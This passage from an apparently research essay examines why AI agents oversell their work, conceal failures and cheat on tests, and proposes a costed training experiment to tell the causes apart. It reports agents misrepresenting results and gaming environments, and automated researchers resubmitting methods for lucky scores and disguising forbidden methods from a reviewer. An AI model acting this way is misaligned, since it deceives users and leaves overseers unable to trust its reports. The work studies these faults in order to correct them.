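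The author suggests that ordinary training could have the same effect. Anthropic's researchers have found activity resembling desperation inside a model that keeps failing tests, and have linked it to cheating. Laboratories prefer tasks that the policy usually fails, so even its successful rollouts may contain a lot of this activity. The reward then strengthens whatever led to success. A rater who judged only the result would have no reason to penalise these rollouts.

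Current agents could also inherit bad habits from older models, which learned to cheat in environments that developers have since removed. Those models' reasoning may remain in the data used to train newer ones. The post mentions this possibility but gives no evidence for it.

The simplest alternative to missing human feedback as an explanation is limited ability. A reader of the Redwood Research post asked how anyone could tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. In many cases, agents quickly admitted faults when asked, which suggests they were able to recognize them. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 gave confident answers when it was unsure is also evidence against inability. But a direct question may help an agent notice a fault, and AI reviewers with no stake in the work missed faults too. Limited ability and missing human feedback probably both contribute.

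| Explanation | What it explains best | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody judges current reports | Overselling and unmentioned failures | Expert judgements of the current policy's reports |
| No consistent user in training | Failure to admit defeat | Rewards for justified admissions on long tasks as well as short ones |
| Exploitable environments | Cheating | Better tests, which the agent can't see or change |
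| Habits reinforced in honest rollouts | Cheating that continues after the tests are fixed | Training that also considers the agent's reasoning |
| Inherited training data | Faults that exist before reinforcement learning begins | Removal of old models' reasoning from the data |
| Limited ability | Faults that the agent misses even when asked | A more capable model |

### What attempted repairs show

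A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues bears on whether a correction would carry over to new tasks. In the study, a model that had learned to cheat in programming environments went on to misbehave more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

This evidence supports the view that exploitable environments cause the problem, since the model's misbehaviour grew out of cheating in them. It also shows how a laboratory could collect plenty of human feedback on chat and still have dishonest agents. That fits the hypothesis that agents need feedback on their own work, but it also casts some doubt on the fourth premise. If a correction doesn't spread from chat to agent tasks, one learned on data analysis might not spread to legal research.

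The second study offers more support for generalisation but less for the need for raters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten faults in other models, including deception, cheating and concealed uncertainty. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents couldn't use benchmark questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

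The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 80% has achieved half of the possible improvement, a share of 0.5. The researchers combined the shares from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a score of zero, where an ordinary average would give 0.33, so an agent couldn't score above zero by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

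For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and on nearly every fault the resulting models did better than the original in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A laboratory that collects expert judgements may likewise need to cover several kinds of work before the policy learns to report honestly in general.

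In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts, which used about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

These repairs required no human judgements of the current policy's outputs. People chose what to measure, and programs and language models did the scoring. This suggests that developers can correct a fault without raters once they have a good measure of it. The success of the repairs doesn't show what caused the faults, because the same repair can work on faults with different causes.

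The study also leaves out the cases most relevant to current agents. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks or automated audits could measure, and they note that harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days. They also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which would follow in an agent's training.

Their automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. Some tried to disguise forbidden methods from the reviewer. A monitor caught these cases and none became a reported result, but the human researchers acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

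### An experiment to decide between the explanations

A laboratory could test the hypothesis by training the same agent with and without expert judgements of its reports. It would start every run from one checkpoint that already oversells its work, and use the same tasks, the same automatic scores and the same number of updates. Only the extra score for the report would differ:

| Version | Extra score for the agent's report |
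|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | None |
| Fresh expert judgements | From a grader retrained every 50 updates on 1,000 new expert reviews of the latest reports |
| Old expert judgements | From a grader trained once on 5,000 expert reviews of the starting checkpoint's reports |
| AI grader | From the same grader without expert reviews, following a fixed rubric |

The version with old judgements is necessary because, without it, a benefit from expert knowledge could be mistaken for a benefit from fresh judgements. Experts would see the full log and have tools to rerun the work. As in Ye and Benton's study, they would write reviews, and a grader trained on those reviews would score all the rollouts.

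With 250 updates of 2,048 rollouts, each run would produce 512,000 rollouts. At $111 and one hour per judgement, as assumed earlier, 5,000 reviews would cost $555,000. The grader would add $169,000 at 33 cents per rollout, for a total of $724,000. For the same amount, the AI-grader version could grade every rollout about four times and average the scores, but this would reduce only the grader's random errors.

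A policy may have learned only to please its grader, so the laboratory would also need audits by experts who took no part in the training and don't know which version wrote each report. The audit tasks should be hard to check and of a kind not used in any of the training runs. Some should contain a planted obstacle, such as a missing month of data, so that the auditors know what an honest report must mention.

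Auditors would record how often agents overstate their work in reports and, separately, how good the work is. They would also check whether the problems an agent reports are real. Otherwise an agent could look honest by adding the same vague warning to every report.

If 35% of the control version's reports oversell, the laboratory needs about 330 audits per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. If each audit takes a full working day, the 1,320 audits for all four versions would cost about $1.2 million. Training results vary by chance, so each version needs at least three runs, with 110 audits per run. If runs of the same version differ widely, the laboratory will need more runs rather than more audits.

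Computing for twelve runs would cost about $12.3 million at the earlier price, and the extra scores would cost $6.5 million. With the audits, the total would be about $20 million.

| Result of the blind audits | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Fresh expert judgements reduce overselling more than any other version | Lack of on-policy human feedback is a real part of the problem |
| Fresh and old expert judgements work equally well, and better than the AI grader | Expert knowledge matters, but freshness doesn't |
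| The AI grader works as well as fresh expert judgements | The agents lacked careful grading of their reports, which needn't come from people |
| Reports become more honest but the work doesn't improve | Rewards caused the overselling, while limited ability may explain the poor work |
| Overselling falls on the training tasks but not on the new ones | The correction doesn't generalise, so the fourth premise fails |
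| Graders' scores rise but overselling doesn't fall on either kind of task | The policy has learned to satisfy its graders |
| No version differs from automatic scores only | The cause lies elsewhere, or neither the experts nor the grader could see the faults |

The last result would need follow-up. After each audited task, the laboratory could ask the agent whether it had completed every instruction. Correct answers would suggest that the agent had the information and left it out, while wrong answers would suggest limited ability. Additional runs in repaired environments would show how much of the cheating comes from faulty tests. To find out whether a successful correction lasts, the laboratory could continue all the runs on automatic scores alone and repeat the audits.

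A cheaper version of the experiment with small models might not work. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that many forms of reinforcement learning failed to make Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learn to cheat. If the control model never develops the fault, the experiment can't show that expert judgements prevent it.
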